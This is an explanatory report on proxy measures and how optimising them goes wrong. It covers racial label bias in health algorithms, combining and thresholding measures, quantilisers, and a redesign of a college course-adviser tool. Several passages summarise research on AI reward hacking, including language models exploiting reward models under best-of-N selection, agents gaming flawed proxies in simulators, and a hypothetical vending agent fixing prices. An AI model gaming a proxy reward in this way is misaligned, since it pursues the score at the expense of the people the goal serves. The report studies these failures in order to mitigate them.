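*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels before training the final model. The designer takes a small sample with equal numbers of Black and white patients and marks who counts as high-risk under each label. For each group, the designer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record and then tries to rebuild it, and measures how quickly its errors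 shrink as it trains on more records. A formula summarizes the result as a single number, which is higher when the group is harder to learn. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two numbers should be close, so the designer chooses the label with the smallest difference.

The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. With total cost as the label, AEquity's scores for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, which means that one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So with 3 percent of the data, AEquity identified the label that had worked better when Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the algorithm. But the answer was already known, and the method checks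 only whether a label selects similar people in each group, not whether those people need care.

Designers can also use AEquity to choose which group to collect more data from. On chest X-rays, doing so cut the gap in accuracy between Black and white patients by 29 to 96.5 percent, depending on the diagnosis. For one diagnosis, consolidation, the gap narrowed but accuracy fell for both groups.

A designer with little money should probably fix the label before collecting more data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged seven datasets, trained models on them, and tested the models on undamaged data. Wrongly marking members of a disadvantaged group as failures did more harm than leaving the group out of the training data, especially when other features revealed who belonged to it. Leaving the group out did less harm than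 researchers usually assume.

Value-added measures and distributional weights are also better proxies than the raw figures they correct, though they still count value in money.

### Combining measures

Averaging several measures is better than using one when their gaps are independent. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a degree that scored 3 had an expected goal value of 1.5, because the goal value and the gap had equal variance. If a designer averages four measures with equally large but independent gaps, the variance of the gap falls to a quarter. A degree that averages 3 then has an expected goal value of 3 × 1/(1 + 1/4) = 2.4.

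Financial measures tend to share their errors. Average salary, employment rates and loan repayment all look better at a college with rich students in an expensive city, so averaging them leaves most of that error in place. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that training a language model against several reward models at once raised its true score only slightly above the starting model's. Errors shared among the reward models may explain this result.

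A weighted sum is still one number to optimise. Suppose a funder adds an index of graduates' pay to an index of their satisfaction. If moving an hour from teaching to interview coaching raises the pay index by 4 points and lowers the satisfaction index by 1, the college gains 3 points. If the funder doubles the weight on satisfaction, the college still gains 2. The weights affect how many hours the college moves, but it has a reason to keep moving hours as long as doing so raises the total. The Financial Times ranking has 21 criteria, and schools can still look for the easiest one to improve.

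The funder could instead require a minimum on every measure, or count only a college's lowest index. A college with 80 for pay and 60 for satisfaction would then gain nothing from further coaching. This protects whatever the funder measures but causes more mistakes. If each of five measures wrongly fails a good college 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 23 percent of good colleges will fail at least one. The simplest option is to publish the measures side by side without a total, which works for a student choosing a course but not for a formula that divides a budget.

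### Limiting the pressure

If a measure is decent but someone is optimizing it too hard, a designer can reduce the pressure to optimize it. The simplest way is to set a threshold, although the pressure stays strong just below it.

Quantilisers apply a similar idea to AI agents. A *q*-quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people would do in the same job, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the main guarantee, which Jessica Taylor proved. Because a quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the ordinary distribution does,

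expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary actions

Suppose one in 10,000 of the sales plans people come up with involves a fraud that would do $1 million of harm. The expected harm from a plan picked at random is $100. A quantiliser that picks at random from the most profitable 10 percent of plans has an expected harm of at most $1,000, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has an expected harm of at most $10,000. If the fraud is the most profitable plan, an agent that maximises profit chooses it every time, and the expected harm is $1 million.

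Quantilising limits performance, since a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 percent does only about as well as someone who thinks of 100 ordinary plans and keeps the best one. It also needs a safe distribution to start from, and one based on ordinary salespeople would include some lies. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that adjusting *q* seems to improve results until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. If an agent makes a fresh choice from the top 10 percent at each step, a harmful plan that takes three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

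The experimental evidence for quantilisers is mixed. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested them on three simulated tasks with a deliberately poor proxy. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right, and an agent that maximised the reward stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three tasks, but better than plain imitation of people in only one, where the theory offered no guarantee. The guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value, and Carey proves that imitation is the safest choice when there are no limits on the gap between the proxy and the true value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds that a similar agent loses little when only a small share of situations give a false reward.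 A comment on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a large model to behave like a quantiliser as an open problem.

Designers can also have the agent maximise the proxy minus a penalty for straying from known behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested this in several simulators, including one where a controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The goal was the patients' health, but the proxy gave high priority to cutting spending on insulin.

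| Controller | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Penalty for unusual combinations of dose and patient state | −47.6 |
| Trained on health directly | −43.4 |

The penalty for unusual doses achieved little because giving slightly less insulin each time looks normal, even as the patient's blood sugar drifts out of the healthy range. Penalising unusual patient states as well recovered most of the possible improvement. However, each row with a penalty shows results at the penalty strength that turned out best for patients' health, which a designer who can't measure the goal couldn't have picked. The method also assumes that the behaviour it stays close to is acceptable, so it would be a poor way to correct a hospital that has long spent too little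 on Black patients.

Liu and colleagues avoid tuning the penalty on the hidden goal by preparing for the worst case. They assume only that the proxy and the goal have a correlation *r* under ordinary behaviour. An agent that raises the proxy by *p* standard deviations, at a distance *d* from ordinary behaviour, is then sure to change the goal by at least

*r* × *p* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*d*² − *p*²)

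When *r* is 0.8, an agent that raises the proxy by 1 with a *d*² of 1.25 will improve the goal by at least 0.5. An agent that raises the proxy by 2 but moves much further from ordinary behaviour, with a *d*² of 13, could worsen the goal by up to 0.2. In five simulated tasks, training on this formula gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as one would expect from a method trained for the worst case. Designers who use the formula still have to guess *r*.

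Designers can also restrict what a system may do. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only replaces the problem of writing a good reward with the problem of writing good constraints. They are probably right about general-purpose agents, but a vending agent's constraints are much easier to write than a complete account of honest business. If the payment system refunds customers automatically, the agent can't refuse to, and an agent that can't email its competitors can't easily fix prices with them.

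### Measuring the goal separately

Most of these methods have a setting that a designer can choose well only by occasionally measuring the goal. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study systems in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the score on the goal itself changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. A designer with a sample of answers scored on both the proxy and the goal can therefore calculate where any turning point is. Maier and colleagues had argued that nobody can locate this point in advance, which remains true when nobody can measure the goal.

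The researchers also tested a softer rule, which picks answers at random but favours those with high scores. In one experiment, the reward model scored answers correctly except in the top 5 percent, where it gave worse answers higher scores. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a well-tuned soft rule had a true score about 10 percent higher than always taking the highest-scoring answer.

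The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* reports that, in robot control tests, a good soft rule raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8 percent with no selection. No single setting was best both for completing tasks and for avoiding safety violations. A setting chosen once can also go out of date, especially if people learn to game the score.

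The measure of the goal has to come from outside the process it checks. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of counties that report their own losses from natural disasters. Sensors can record how severe a disaster was, whatever a county reports. The method uses the sensor data to find counties with similar damage, separates those whose reports look distorted, and takes the average difference between the two groups' reports as the reporting error. For colleges that report their own graduates' pay, tax records could take the place of the sensors. The method assumes that the reporting process doesn't affect the sensors. In its simplest form, it also assumes that every distorted report is wrong by the same amount, which seems unlikely for counties or colleges.

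Designers can also decide in advance when to drop the proxy. Suppose a funder surveys 200 graduates each year, and 70 percent say they would choose their course again. A fall of 5 points could easily be chance, but a fall of 10 points would be about twice the typical random change between two years. The funder could announce that it will stop rewarding pay if that share falls by 10 points while pay rises. If it waits until then to decide, colleges that do well on pay will have a strong reason to defend the measure. Those colleges will also have a reason to influence the survey, so someone independent of them should run it and choose whom to ask.

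### Appeals and explanations

Even a good measure will be wrong about some people, and an appeal lets them challenge the result. European Union law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human review them. In 2017, a US federal judge ruled that Houston teachers could go to trial over scores their school district used in dismissals, because the teachers could not check the private company's calculations behind the scores. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

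An explanation is useful only if it states what the score measures. The patient with predicted costs of $7,200 could have disputed a letter saying "you did not qualify because we expect your care to cost less than $8,000", but not one saying "you have a low risk score". Even with the first letter, an ordinary appeal would have failed because the prediction was correct. Appeals can correct errors in applying a measure, but patients can correct the measure itself only if they have a say in choosing it. Appeals also take time and confidence, so they may mostly help people who are already well served.

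Human review can add errors as well as remove them. Doctors who reviewed Impact Pro's scores barely changed the share of Black patients enrolled. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with a risk score. When judges saw the score, their probability of jailing a rich defendant fell from 59.5 to 44.4 percent, and their probability of jailing a poor one rose from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. An organisation that lets people override a score should therefore record when they do so and for whom.

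### Richer models of value

The most ambitious proposals would give AI systems a better account of what people value than a single reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out the reasons behind people's choices, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. On that view, an AI course adviser should ask why a student wants a high salary, as a good adviser would. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick" models of value that could distinguish a lasting value from a passing wish. Both papers argue for a direction of research, and neither tests a working system.

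Researchers have tested some ways to collect richer accounts of what people value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans what an AI system should consider when it answers difficult personal questions, such as one about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers linked the answers into a map. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, which is a good result for the process but doesn't show that a model trained on the map would give better advice.

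Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and did equally well at mathematics and language. The model had no profit target in the trial, so the results can't show whether it would still follow such principles if it had one.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes avoiding maximisation altogether. It criticises quantilisers for still relying on a utility function, and explores agents that have none. Such an agent might aim to earn enough to keep a shop open and then stop trying to earn more. Someone still has to decide how much is enough, and a shop run this way may lose customers to one that maximises.

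### Redesigning the course adviser

The imaginary course adviser from the beginning of this report ranks every degree by average salary after four years. Suppose it offers a student these four courses (the figures are invented).

| Course | Average pay | Median pay, adjusted for local prices | Students who finish | Graduates who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, big-city college | $92,000 | $66,000 | 71% | 58% |
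| Nursing, local college | $68,000 | $67,000 | 84% | 79% |
| Film, private college | $46,000 | $27,000 | 62% | 60% |
| Social work, local college | $43,000 | $45,000 | 80% | 76% |

The designer starts by writing down the goal, which is to help students find a course that they will finish, can afford and will still be glad they took years later. Writing this down shows that pay is directly relevant only to whether students can afford the course.

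The designer next replaces average pay with the median, adjusted for local prices. Film falls below social work, because a few very successful directors had raised its average, and finance falls just below nursing. The designer also combines several years of graduates for small courses, and leaves out people who are raising children, rather than counting their earnings as zero. These changes remove some noise and the advantage of expensive cities. They don't show how much each course adds to pay, since finance may attract students who would have earned well anyway. The list also still ranks courses by pay, and nursing's $1,000 lead over finance is meaningless.

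The designer therefore stops ranking courses by pay and sets a floor. If a graduate needs $36,000 a year to cover rent, food, loan payments and tax, film gets a warning and the other three courses do not. Social work no longer ranks below finance merely because it pays less. The floor uses pay to judge whether a graduate can get by, which is the purpose pay suits best. It will still be wrong about some courses near the floor, so the tool shows a range for each figure and marks courses whose range includes $36,000. Film stays visible with its warning, because a student with savings may reasonably choose it.

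The tool then shows completion rates and graduates' opinions beside pay, with no total score. The student can see that finance has the lowest share of graduates who would choose it again. The new columns cover two more parts of the goal, but both can mislead. Colleges that admit well-prepared students have higher completion rates, and unhappy graduates may ignore the survey. The columns also leave out the benefit of social work to other people. Estimates of such benefits are too rough to present as figures, so the tool describes what graduates of each course do and lets the student judge.

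Even without a ranking, the tool has to list some course first, and many people will choose whatever is at the top. The designer can show the courses that meet the minimum standard in random order, much as a quantiliser picks at random among good options. A college then can't move a course up the list by raising its graduates' pay from $60,000 to $70,000. The tool can also ask what the student hopes to get from a degree before it shows any figures, which may reduce the risk of value capture. Students can still sort the columns by pay, and preventing them from doing so would be patronising.

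Colleges can challenge wrong data, and students can see why a course has a warning. Finally, the designer tests whether the new tool helps. For one year, a random half of its users get the old salary list instead. Three years later, an independent group asks both halves whether they are still enrolled and glad of their choice. If the new version does no better, the designer goes back to a simpler one. The test would provide the first real evidence on whether the redesign works, but only after thousands of students had used the tool. This approach also costs far more than sorting a spreadsheet.

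### When a crude number is fairer

The redesigned tool is harder to check than the original. Anyone can confirm that $92,000 is more than $68,000, but a description of what social workers do may reflect the prejudices of whoever wrote it. Vague criteria have been used to discriminate before. In the 1920s Harvard began to give more weight to applicants' "character", largely to reduce the number of Jewish students, as the sociologist Jerome Karabel documents in *The Chosen* (2005). Exam marks would have been a narrower measure of merit, but much harder to manipulate for that purpose.

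The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that had relied on teachers and parents to suggest children for its gifted programme. When the district gave every child a screening test instead, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified. Training an algorithm on human judgements instead of a crude outcome can also build old prejudice into it. Coston gives the example of St George's, a medical school in London, where an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions screened out women and ethnic minorities.

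This is a strong argument against replacing a number with an adviser's general impression. It is weaker against the changes to the course tool, most of which replace one published figure with another or show several. It also doesn't justify using a number that is systematically wrong. Impact Pro's cost predictions were consistent and easy to audit, but the tool still passed over sicker Black patients.

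Discretion does less harm when people commit to their criteria early. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever the man had, whether education or street experience. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning who the candidates were.
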